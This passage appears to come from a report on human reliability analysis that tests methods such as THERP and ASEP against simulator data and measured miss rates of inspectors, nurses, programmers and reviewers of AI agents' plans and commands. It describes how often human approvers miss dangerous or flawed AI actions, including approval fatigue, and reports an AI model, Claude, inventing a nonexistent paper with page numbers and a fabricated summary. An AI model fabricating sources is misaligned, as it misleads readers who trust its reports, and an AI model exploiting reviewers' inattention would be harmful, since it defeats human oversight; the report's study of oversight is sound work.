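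The tasks resembled routine maintenance and didn't require anyone to diagnose an unfamiliar problem. The methods' weaknesses included diagnosis in THERP and rule violations in HEART. Both matter for reviewers, who have to judge whether a step makes sense and may approve it without reading it.

Boring and colleagues also describe two smaller tests. Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated manufacturing job under 12 different conditions and counted how often they failed to stop a machine in time for maintenance. The overall error rate was 0.029. THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the multiplier used, and SLIM, which relies on experts' ratings, gave 0.037.

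These are good estimates of the average. But judges who ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty did poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.38. They expected the number of tasks to matter most, while motivation and the amount of information to handle mattered more. The judges weren't HRA experts, which may explain some of this. THERP couldn't distinguish the 12 conditions at all, because it had no adjustments for the factors that Zimolong varied.

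Maguire applied HEART to helicopter and aircraft tasks such as landing and hovering, and his estimated error rates were within a factor of 10 of rates from US Army records. He had to adjust the recorded rates upward because crews rarely report harmless errors, so the figures he tested HEART against were partly estimates.

### Forty-five failures in 4,071 tasks

*A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) reports a larger set of observations, from the simulator examinations that US reactor operators took in 1991 and 1992 to keep their licenses. The operators failed 45 of the 4,071 critical tasks they attempted, or 1.1%.

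ASEP is a simplified version of THERP that Swain published in 1987 for engineers without much training in HRA. He intended its estimates to be somewhat too high, to allow for causes of error that an analyst might overlook. Four examiners, working with an HRA specialist, used ASEP to estimate HEPs for a random sample of 162 tasks and for all 45 failed tasks. Scaled up to the full set of tasks, the estimates implied about 89 failures, twice the actual number. Allowing for chance, ASEP probably overestimated the number of failures by a factor of 1.2 to 4.

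An average error of a factor of two is small by HRA's standards, but the average doesn't show one problem. Gore and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by estimated HEP.

| Estimated HEP | Tasks (approx.) | Average estimate | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.022 | 2,789 | 0.011 | 25 | 0.009 |
| 0.022 to 0.042 | 854 | 0.032 | 16 | 0.019 |
| 0.049 to 0.19 | 427 | 0.076 | 4 | 0.009 |

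The tasks the analysts considered riskiest failed no more often than those they considered safest. There were only four failures, but even ten would have meant a rate of 0.023, less than a third of the estimate.

Random error in the estimates would produce some of this pattern. When analysts' estimates scatter widely, the highest ones tend to be those that erred upward by chance, so they look the worst when compared with the actual failure rates. In a separate statistical test, the estimates rose with the true failure rates, so they weren't pure noise. However, Gore and colleagues couldn't work out a reliable correction because, with 45 failures, the data were consistent with too many different relationships between estimated and true rates.

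The paper calls the work a limited assessment, not a validation. The examination reports said little about each plant's controls or procedures, so the examiners filled the gaps from experience. The operators also knew that something was about to go wrong, which a crew on a normal shift would not know.

### Crews in the Halden simulator

In the most careful test, 14 crews of licensed operators responded to simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway without knowing in advance what would happen, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how the crews would do. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports that the people who analyzed the crews' performance hadn't seen the predictions, and the people who assessed the predictions didn't see the crew data until they had finished their review.

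The crews faced two kinds of accident, each with a standard version and a harder one. In the first, a tube burst in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water into steam. In the second, the steam generators lost their water supply. The organizers made some versions harder by giving crews false or missing instrument readings. *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Liao, Bone and colleagues, 2012) lists how many crews failed each task, and *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes what the crews faced.

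| Task | Readings | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Relief valve correctly shown as open | 0 of 7 |
| Same | Relief valve wrongly shown as closed | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Normal | 0 of 10 |
| Same | Two of three level gauges stuck too high | 7 of 10 |
| Find and isolate the steam generator with the burst tube | Normal | At most 1 of 14 |
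| Same | Radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 |

The false valve reading caused every crew to fail a task that every crew completed without it. The stuck gauges were almost as harmful. Under the written procedure, crews were to start emergency cooling when the water level fell below 12% in two steam generators, but the gauges never showed this. Several crews were absorbed in following the procedure and didn't consider whether the readings made sense. The harder versions of the second and third tasks also had other complications, so bad readings don't account for all the extra failures in those tasks.

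Many of the predictions were far too low for the hardest tasks. One team using ASEP gave an HEP of 0.025 for the relief valve with the false reading. If that were correct and the crews failed independently, all seven crews would fail about once in 160 billion tries. The team had assumed that crews following written emergency procedures no longer needed to diagnose anything. It gave the same HEP to another task that only 2 of 14 crews failed.

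Liao and colleagues also give an example of an ASEP estimate that looks too high. The estimate was a 0.312 chance that a crew that had missed the deadline for starting emergency cooling would also fail to start it in the next 25 minutes. Seven crews missed the deadline, and all seven started cooling within those 25 minutes. This is much weaker evidence that the estimate was wrong, since a true HEP of 0.312 would produce no failures in seven attempts about 7% of the time.

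Most teams had used THERP's dependence model for these crews, and their estimates were too high as well. In the simulator, the situation kept changing after the first failure, which gave the crews new information. The NRC concludes that analysts pay too much attention to fixed features, such as whether the same crew is using the same procedure, and too little to what that crew will learn next. A reviewer who approves a flawed step of an AI's plan may likewise notice the flaw afterward, but only if a later step contradicts it.

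The predictions often failed to rank the tasks in order of difficulty, especially in the burst-tube scenarios. Some teams gave HEPs that differed by less than a factor of ten between very easy and very hard tasks. Others correctly identified what would trouble the crews but didn't raise their HEPs to match. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so the NRC warns regulators against assuming that a particular method always gives a safe overestimate. ASEP, for example, overestimated failures by a factor of two in the licensing examinations but underestimated them by a factor of up to 40 at Halden.

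### The repeat with American crews

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a second study, which used a training simulator at a US plant, with four crews and nine teams of analysts. At least two teams used each method, so the organizers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts. The report found that the predictions were closer together than at Halden and mostly fell as the tasks got easier.

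These results are encouraging but rest on very few events. All four crews failed one task, three of the four failed another, and none failed the other two. A team guessing at random would have ranked the two failed tasks as harder than the other two one time in six.

It is also unclear why the predictions improved. Unlike at Halden, the analysts visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the trainers. But some of them had taken part in the first study, and most knew its results. For example, the ASEP teams now included diagnosis, having seen what happened when it was left out. Analysts may also be better at predicting how crews from their own country will perform. If the visit did help, the equivalent for an AI plan would be to watch reviewers at work before estimating their miss rate.

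### How far analysts agree

In an earlier exercise run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, fifteen teams analyzed the same tasks at a German reactor. The exercise measured how closely their results agreed, but not how accurate they were. Boring and colleagues describe how the organizers removed sources of disagreement one by one. At first the teams divided the maintenance work so differently that their results could hardly be compared. The organizers then told every team which errors to analyze, but the HEPs still varied widely.

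For the last round, the organizers fixed everything except the probability the teams had to estimate, which was the chance that someone would fail to notice that a side port on a valve had not closed. The estimates varied less than before but still differed considerably. Even teams using the same method, THERP, disagreed because they looked up the error in different tables or chose different rows of the same table.

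Teams using THERP nevertheless agreed with each other more closely than teams using any other method in the exercise. THERP's results also matched those from SLIM, but some teams had used THERP's numbers to calibrate SLIM, so the match was not independent confirmation. The organizers compared only single values, and some of the disagreements might disappear if the comparison included each team's uncertainty bounds.

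Analysts can also give a task similar HEPs for different reasons. In the US study, one team might expect the crew to misunderstand the situation, while another expected it to carry out the response badly. Forester, Liao and colleagues think this calls the methods' reliability into question, because an important purpose of the analysis is to find out what to fix. A plant that believed the first team would improve its displays, while one that believed the second would have its crew practice the actions.

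Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the methods' instructions, which left teams to differ over how finely to divide a task, how long each part would take and which performance shaping factor should cover a given problem. Analysts also drew different conclusions from interviews with the same plant's trainers, and some gave less credit for recovering from errors because they wanted a cautious result. ASEP teams agreed with each other somewhat more than SPAR-H teams did.

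Training and supervision can bring estimates closer together without making them more accurate. In a trial run for the study of licensing examinations, two examiners each used ASEP on the same five tasks, and their estimates differed by anywhere from 10% to a factor of four. One HRA specialist then adjusted both sets to make the choices consistent, which reduced the largest difference to 40%. But the specialist had no way of knowing whose original estimates were better.

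*Validation of a Formal Method for Human Error Rate Prediction* (Son, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) builds on research that combines a formal model of a task with CREAM to calculate error rates automatically. Automating the calculation could remove disagreements about the arithmetic, but somebody still has to describe the task and its conditions.

### Why rare errors are hard to test

Fourteen crews is a large group for a simulator experiment but too few to measure a small HEP. If no crew fails, the true HEP could be one in a thousand, one in a million, or even as high as 0.19, since at that rate all 14 crews would still succeed about 5% of the time. The Halden organizers calculated uncertainty bounds for each task. For tasks that no crew failed, the bounds spanned about three orders of magnitude, so almost any low prediction was consistent with the results.

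Seven failures out of seven are much more informative. They are hard to reconcile with an HEP below about 0.65, because even at that rate all seven crews would fail only about 5% of the time. The evidence that analysts underestimated error rates on the hardest tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence about the easy ones.

Running more trials improves the estimate only slowly. With a true HEP of 0.001, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts, and it is impractical to put a crew through the same accident scenario that many times. Researchers can make the scenario harder until people fail, but then they learn about an unusually difficult situation rather than the ordinary one.

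Simulators also differ from plants in ways that push the error rate in opposite directions. Crews in a simulator expect trouble and are more alert, which should reduce their errors. But the Halden and US studies often set stricter deadlines than a plant's risk assessment would, to produce a clear success or failure. Some crews that counted as failures went on to complete the task and bring the accident under control, so the failure rates are too high to use directly in a risk assessment.

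Reviewers' miss rates are much easier to test because they are larger. A reviewer who misses 30% of flaws will miss about 30 in a set of 100, which is enough for a useful estimate.

### What the newer databases add

Two newer projects collect data from crews' routine simulator training. SACADA, which the NRC developed with the operator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant, records how crews perform on each part of a training scenario and the conditions they face. HuREX, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, is a procedure for extracting errors and opportunities for error from simulator records.

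Both address a weakness of accident reports, which describe what went wrong but not how often people did the same thing correctly. Routine training also provides far more observations than a special experiment. Records of the conditions let researchers compare error rates with and without a particular difficulty, instead of asking experts how much it matters.

Researchers are using simulator records to revise the methods' numbers. Park and colleagues' counts of uncorrected errors in South Korean control rooms, given above, came from an analysis done as part of an effort to update IDHEAS-ECA. In a 2026 experiment, Yang and Park estimated dependence weights for THERP, an older method, to help update it too.

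Analysts can't test an HEP against the records they used to choose it, because it will match them. A test needs new observations, preferably with predictions made in advance, as at Halden. The databases also don't show whether two analysts will describe the same task in the same way. They cover operators in control rooms, so they are of limited help in predicting the errors of someone reading a plan at a desk.

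### Two readings of the evidence

Defenders of HRA can point out that most of Kirwan's analysts produced estimates that correlated with the true rates, and that the US teams mostly ranked the tasks sensibly. The consultancy Jensen Hughes (2020) lists parts of THERP as outdated but says its rates for carrying out actions work well for many nuclear plant scenarios. Defenders can also argue that an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can still help a plant decide which of two procedures to rewrite first. Breaking a task into steps can also reveal a confusing display, whatever error rate the analyst assigns.

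Critics reply that the estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten or more and depend on who does the analysis. The ranking also tends to fail for the tasks that matter most. At Halden, the largest underestimates were for the tasks that most crews failed, and in the licensing examinations, the tasks rated riskiest were no riskier than those rated safest. A plant that relied on either set of estimates could have spent money on the wrong problem.

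The defenders have the better case for familiar, step-by-step work, which is what Kirwan tested. But reviewing a plan is largely a matter of noticing that something doesn't make sense, and the critics have the better case for that kind of work. A designer also needs more precision than HRA has shown. Kirwan's standard would count an estimate of 0.1 as accurate even if the reviewer's true miss rate were 0.5, and that difference matters a great deal for the 69-step plan described earlier.

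### How much of this concerns checking

Almost none of these tests measured how well HRA predicts a checker's miss rate. The account of Kirwan's results by Boring and colleagues has no separate figure for checkers. The final round at Ispra did concern failing to notice a fault, but it compared the teams only with one another, and no one counted how often real workers missed the open port.

In their study of licensing examinations, Gore and colleagues didn't use ASEP's HEPs for a second person who checks the first person's work, because the examiners were grading individuals. An operator who made a mistake failed the task even if a colleague caught it. The factor of two is therefore not evidence for or against THERP's 0.10 for a routine check or the similar figures in ASEP.

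The two simulator studies tested control room crews responding to accidents, and no one had the separate job of approving a colleague's work. Four of the tasks required the crew to work out what was happening despite a false or missing reading. Three are in the Halden table. In the fourth, from the US study, a gauge showed water flowing to the steam generators when none was arriving, and all four crews realized this in time. Across the four tasks, crews failed in 21 of 35 attempts.

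The 60% combines tasks with different deadlines, and some of the crews understood the problem but acted too late, so it isn't a miss rate for reviewers. But even though these crews were trained professionals who expected trouble, they often accepted a plausible reading that was wrong. A reviewer who reads in an AI's plan that a backup exists is in a similar position, usually with fewer other sources to check.

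## What measurements of real checkers show

THERP assigns checkers a miss rate between 0.01 and 0.20, depending on the kind of check. Researchers have measured miss rates for factory inspectors, nurses, programmers and people who review the work of AI agents. Most of these rates are above THERP's range, and the highest are for checks that require more than comparing something with a clear standard.

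### Visible defects

Sandia, where Swain developed THERP, later tested people who inspect parts for nuclear weapons. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) describes a test in which 82 working inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a miss rate of 15%. They also rejected 35% of the sound parts.

The 15% miss rate is within THERP's range and near the better end of the factory results that Swain and Guttmann had, in which inspectors missed 10% to 70% of defects. But THERP has no figure to compare with the 35%, and the 15% has to be interpreted alongside it, because an inspector who is quick to reject will catch more defects without being any better at recognizing them.

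### Discrimination and reluctance

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for tasks such as watching radar screens, separates how well a checker can tell good from bad and how willing the checker is to reject. It assumes that flawed items look worse than sound ones on average, but that the two groups overlap. The checker rejects anything that looks worse than some cutoff. With *m* as the miss rate, *a* as the false alarm rate and *z* as the function that converts a probability into a position on the bell curve,

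$$d' = z(1-m) - z(a) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(1-m) + z(a)\right]$$

Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. The cutoff, *c*, is positive for a checker who is reluctant to reject and negative for one who rejects readily. The Sandia inspectors had a *d′* of about 1.42 and a *c* of about −0.33.

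Holding *d′* at 1.42 and moving only the cutoff gives very different miss rates.

| False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 44% | 10% |
| 35% (measured) | 15% (measured) |
| 5% | 59% |
| 1% | 82% |

These inspectors would have to reject 44% of the sound parts to match THERP's miss rate of 0.10 for a routine check with written materials. If they rejected only 5%, they would miss more than half the defects. These figures are rough because the calculation treats 82 people as one average inspector and assumes that the sound and defective parts vary equally. Still, a designer can learn little about how good a checker is from a miss rate without the false alarm rate.

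The distinction also affects what to fix. Better lighting, better displays or more training can raise *d′*, but a reluctant checker may need none of these and may instead be afraid of holding up production.

### Rare flaws

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

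Later experiments in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) traced this to the cutoff. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from clutter about as well, but were more reluctant to report them. Several attempts to shift the cutoff back failed, but short bursts of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked.

Some reluctance is rational. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should reject an item only when

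$$\frac{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{flawed})}{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{sound})} > \frac{1-f}{f} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

where *f* is the flaw rate. Suppose the two kinds of mistake cost the same. A checker with a *d′* of 1.42 who follows this rule will miss 24% of flaws when half the items are flawed, 80% when a tenth are, and over 99% when one in a hundred is. Real people don't go nearly that far. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the ideal miss rate at one flaw in a hundred is 24% again. A reviewer who gets complaints about delays and never hears about missed flaws has the costs the wrong way round.

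This rise in the miss rate partly undoes the benefit of a better AI. If a planner's flaw rate falls from 10% to 1% and the reviewer's miss rate stays the same, a tenth as many flaws get through. If the miss rate instead rises from 16% to 30%, as Wolfe measured, the share of all steps that are flawed and approved falls from 1.6% to 0.3%, so about a fifth as many get through. The exact ratio may not carry over from luggage images to plans, but the factory inspectors in the THERP handbook also did worse when defects were rare.

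### Long watches

*The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) reports the classic experiment on attention. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep watch. Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial one step each second. Twelve times every half hour, it moved two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half hour. Most of the increase came by the end of the first hour, which fits SPAR-H's advice that people get worse at monitoring after about 30 minutes.

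A drop like this can come from weaker discrimination, growing reluctance to respond, or both. Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found that discrimination itself declined when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Reviewing the steps of a plan against a goal stated pages earlier also loads memory. Reviewers can usually slow the pace, but they may be in a hurry to finish.

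### Medicines

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to use either a single check or a double check while treating a simulated patient. They planted two kinds of error. Nurses could catch one by reading the label on a vial, which takes little judgment. The other was a wrong dose for the patient's weight, which also takes some arithmetic to catch.

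With a single check, the nurses missed the wrong vial 46% of the time and the wrong dose 91% of the time. With a double check, they caught every wrong vial but missed 67% of the wrong doses. The trial was small, and its results are compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large benefit from double-checking doses. The single-check rates are still hard to reconcile with THERP. A wrong vial meets the condition THERP sets for its table, because anyone who looks at the vial can see what the label says. The table gives a miss probability of 0.10 for a routine check with written materials, and the nurses missed the wrong vial more than four times as often.

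Studies on hospital wards give less support for having a second nurse check medication. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, summarizes several of them. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm compared with single-checking. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in a children's hospital, who carried out over 90% of required double-checks. The second nurse checked independently in only 1% of administrations. Required double-checks were not significantly associated with errors, but double-checks that nurses chose to do were associated with a small but significant reduction.

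The trial and the ward studies don't really contradict each other. Nurses in a simulation know that somebody is watching. On a ward, one nurse may ask another, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?", which gives away the answer. Nurses at one hospital described a worse habit, which they called the "goldfish check": a colleague looks at a bag of saline from so far away that they could only confirm it has no goldfish in it. Such checks add to *s*, the share of checks that don't really happen, in the formula given earlier.

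### Checks that have become habits

Nuclear plants have the same problem. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) describe a review of human checking that their consultancy supported at a British nuclear licensee. Two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff paid little attention to what the other person had done, assumed that somebody else would spot any error, and were reluctant to challenge a superior. Their low opinion of these checks had spread to the more important checks that were supposed to be independent.

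Watson and Sides also searched for evidence that the standard kinds of check work. They found no evidence on how effective several of the checks used by nuclear and energy companies are, including peer-checking. They conclude that the industry is confident in human checks despite a lack of evidence.

They give no miss rate, and their one claim that resembles a statistic is ambiguous. They say in one place that a large proportion of the licensee's human failures involved checks, and in another that a large proportion of the checks were subject to routine failure. The first could be true at a plant where checkers almost never fail. If 10 of a year's 20 human failures involved a check, that would be half the failures but possibly a tiny share of many thousands of checks.

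They recommend designing each check around a stated purpose and a realistic level of reliability, instead of adding one after every accident. Human Reliability describes a plant that kept adding checks to an error-prone job until it had seven. The workers did all seven together, presumably each trusting that another was checking properly.

### Code and spreadsheets

Inspectors have to understand a program to find its faults. *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections* (Hatton, 2008) analyzed 308 inspections by industrial engineers in workshops over three years. Engineers working alone found about 53% of the faults, and pairs found about 76%. The fastest engineers found faults at ten times the rate of the slowest, compared with the four-to-one spread that Swain and Guttmann assumed for workers' error rates.

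Hatton mainly tested whether a checklist helps, and he found no evidence that it does. THERP assumes that a checker without written materials misses twice as many errors as one with them. That may be right for valves, where a list tells the checker which one to look at next. But a programmer already has every line in view, and a reminder to look for common faults doesn't explain what a particular line is supposed to do.

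Results for spreadsheets are similar. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave students a spreadsheet with planted errors. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%.

The next table compares each team's miss rate with the rate to expect if its members missed errors independently.

| Error | One person misses | Team misses | Team, if independent |
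|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| Wrong dose | 91% | 67% | 83% |
| Fault in code | 47% | 24% | 22% |
| Spreadsheet error (team of three) | 37% | 17% | 5% |

THERP's miss rate of 0.10 to 0.20 for a single checker is much too optimistic here, but its assumption of high dependence looks too pessimistic for pairs. Applied to the measured rate for individuals, that assumption predicts that pairs would miss 35% of the code faults, but they missed only 24%. For three people, it predicts that 17% of the spreadsheet errors would get through, which matches the measured rate.

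Human Reliability also summarizes a review by McMullan and colleagues (2023) of two-person checks outside healthcare, which found only nine quantitative studies and no evidence that pairs did better than individuals. In three studies of chemical manufacturing, pairs cross-checked the automation less and detected fewer of its failures than people working alone. In proofreading and visual search, pairs sometimes found more surface errors, while individuals found more of the errors that depended on context. Most of the participants were students and the samples were small, but the pattern fits what the nurses did. A second person helps if both people do the whole check, but can do harm if each relies on the other to do it.

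### Reviewing what an agent has done

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, says that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and what the overseer can do about them. The measurements vary a great deal with detectability.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 people who use AI agents at least weekly to review finished agent runs and say whether the agent had completed its task successfully. The tasks included screening job applicants and sorting news articles, and every run contained an error. In 23 sessions, the reviewers had the usual chat window, with the prompt, a progress list and the output. In another 23, they also had a diagram of the steps the agent had taken.

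They were wrong in 16 sessions with the chat window alone, a miss rate of 70%, and in 8 sessions with the diagram, or 35%. The diagram helped more with some errors than with others.

| Error | Missed, chat only | Missed, with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted a fictional town as a place in Europe | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Prompt sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
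| Prompt left out one of three sheets | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 5 of 5 | 4 of 6 |

A reviewer can see a missing branch or a crossed connection in a diagram, but has to doubt a made-up town before looking it up. The earlier case of the nonexistent backup is similar.

Much of the 70% miss rate comes from reviewers who barely checked. In 13 of the chat sessions, reviewers looked only at the output or did nothing that the researchers could classify as a check, and they missed the error in 12. One reviewer saw that three applications had gone in and three rows had come out and assumed the result was correct, comparing this to trusting the total on a bank statement. In the other 10 sessions, reviewers compared one source with another, such as the prompt with the output, and still missed the error 4 times. Counting the 13 sessions as skipped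 checks gives an *s* of 0.57 and an *m* of 0.4. With these values, the formula predicts a miss rate of 0.74, close to the 0.70 that Wu, Wang and colleagues observed.

These are true miss rates, because the researchers knew that every run was wrong. With no correct runs, there is no false alarm rate, and a reviewer who called every run a failure would have had a perfect score. The diagram might have made people more suspicious in general instead of better at spotting errors. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the diagram helped much more with some errors than with others. But with 5 or 6 sessions in each cell, those differences are uncertain.

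### Reviewing a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) is closer to the case of a person approving a plan. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking flights or paying a credit card bill. An AI agent wrote a plan for each task, and three of the six plans were flawed. About half the participants (127) couldn't edit the plans and only said whether they trusted that each plan could give a correct result.

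Averaged over the tasks, these 127 people distrusted the flawed plans about 13% of the time and the sound plans just as often. The miss rate was therefore 87% and the false alarm rate 13%, which makes *d′* zero, so as a group they showed no ability to tell a flawed plan from a sound one. A warning would make them reject more sound plans in the same proportion as flawed ones. The miss rate alone could not show this, because people who can tell the plans apart but are too trusting can also have a high miss rate.

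This result needs some qualification, because the study counted a plan as flawed if it departed from what an expert would write, but asked participants about the outcome. On its own, the agent got the right result 78% of the time from the flawed plan for the credit card bill, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The plan for exchanging currency is a cleaner test because its result was wrong every time. It put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. About 84% of participants trusted this plan, but they were ordinary people recruited online, with no training in how the agent handled a step.

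The other 121 participants could edit the plans. On a five-point quality scale, the currency plan improved from 2.0 to about 2.3, but all three sound plans got worse, falling from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The earlier calculation for a 69-step plan assumed that every rejected step gets a sound replacement, which is too generous for reviewers like these.

A reviewer might do better after answering a question that forces some thought. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained one planted error each: an incorrect step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the participant's written comments identified it, so rejecting the plan was not enough. They call accepting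 a flawed plan "overreliance", which is the miss rate, and rejecting a sound one "underreliance", which is the false alarm rate.

One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, and another had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed or changed. Overreliance was lowest in the assumption group and highest in the what-if group. The difference between those two was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who were asked no question. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful than the assumption question.

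Even that modest result is uncertain, because the raw and adjusted figures conflict. In the raw figures, people who looked for assumptions were more likely to make an accurate comment than people who had no question. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for individual differences, they estimated that the people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of doing so. A reversed label in the analysis would explain the conflict, but as it stands, the study is weak support for any particular question.

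### Approval rates

Far more data exist on how often people approve an AI's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running a command. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

An approval rate alone is not enough to calculate a miss rate. Suppose 1 command in 100 is harmful. A user who rejects every harmful command, plus 2 safe ones in every 100 commands, approves 97% and misses nothing harmful. A user who rejects 3 in 100 at random also approves 97%, but misses 97% of the harmful commands. Anthropic suggests that a high approval rate may be a sign of habit. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

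Anthropic also ran a test with commands known to be dangerous, which does give a miss rate. According to the blog Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so they missed 86%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

The fall from 17% to 5% resembles Mackworth's result, but the testers' false alarm rate is needed to tell whether they had stopped noticing danger or had just become less willing to block commands. The comparison with the classifier also needs false alarm rates, since any checker can block more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall. Anthropic published the comparison to justify letting the classifier replace the user's approval by default, so it had a stake in the outcome. However, the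 testers did so poorly that the method would have to be very unfair to them for a fair one to put their miss rate anywhere near THERP's range.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual commands by reflex. That may be true, but developers can also reject a sound plan because they changed their minds or because their original request was vague. The rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many of the other 61% were flawed.

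Records of caught errors have a different gap, because they leave out the errors that everyone missed and so don't give the total needed to calculate a miss rate. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced, noticed and fixed each recorded error while a person and several AI agents ran experiments together. Of the errors that an agent didn't catch in its own work, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent did. The person checked whether results made physical sense, while the agents mostly found problems in code and logs, which is useful to know when dividing up the work.

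Some studies with planted errors don't measure detection either. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) put bugs into AI-written code for 917 programming students. The students could run the code against tests, which showed that it failed. Their success on the next attempt measures how well they could repair code they knew was broken, whereas a plan reviewer normally isn't told that the plan contains an error.

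### Trusting an answer that is wrong

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own tend to rely on it too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence. Without help, people got 28.4% right. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, they got 38.3% right, about the same as the model alone (37.7%).

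About two thirds of the benefit came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The study had only 122 such questions, so it can't rule out a real gain of that size. But people tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount its second, even when the second was correct. When the researchers had people answer parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, this lopsided pattern didn't appear.

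These figures measure accuracy at answering questions, not miss rates for reviewing, since nobody had to approve or reject the model's answer. They do allow an estimate of how strongly human and AI errors correlate, which the earlier discussion of Radpour's proposal lacked. In the full set of questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and in 8.9% of cases the model was wrong and people were right. This gives a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3, depending on whether the calculation uses individuals or the majority answer. By the earlier table, a correlation of 0.3 would nearly double the share of hazards that both miss.

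Part of that correlation arises because nearly everyone got some of the questions wrong, such as those from a very hard academic exam. Errors on a single kind of task might be less correlated. Xu and colleagues found that people and the model had different strengths on some kinds of task. In tests of deception, for example, people noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might differ from the model in other ways.

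Over-reliance takes another form when an agent works through many steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports from interviews and observations that some users saw an agent continue after its first mistake, expected it to correct itself later, and so overlooked where the error began. A reviewer who reads a plan in order could easily assume that a later step will correct a doubtful one.

An earlier version of the Human Reliability article on checking cited a paper about checks in the nuclear industry that didn't exist. Claude had invented the reference, including page numbers, and had supplied a detailed summary of the paper's methods and results when asked. A reader discovered the error when trying to find the paper.

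### When experts disagree about what is flawed

Measuring any of these miss rates requires somebody to know which items are flawed, and that may not be possible for the plans that take the most judgment. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and agreement was 68% among the judgments they made with strong confidence afterwards.

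Baig and colleagues built a benchmark using only pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed. On these 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%, and the best AI model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The remaining 23% and 40% are rates of disagreement about which proposal is better. They are not miss rates, because both proposals in a pair might be sound or both flawed.

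Some of the disagreement had an ordinary cause that discussion could correct, such as one researcher misreading a proposal the first time. But the researchers also disagreed about how well a technique would work, and nobody had run the experiments. Two competent reviewers may count different flaws when a question like that is unsettled.

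## A worked estimate for an AI plan and the assumptions behind it

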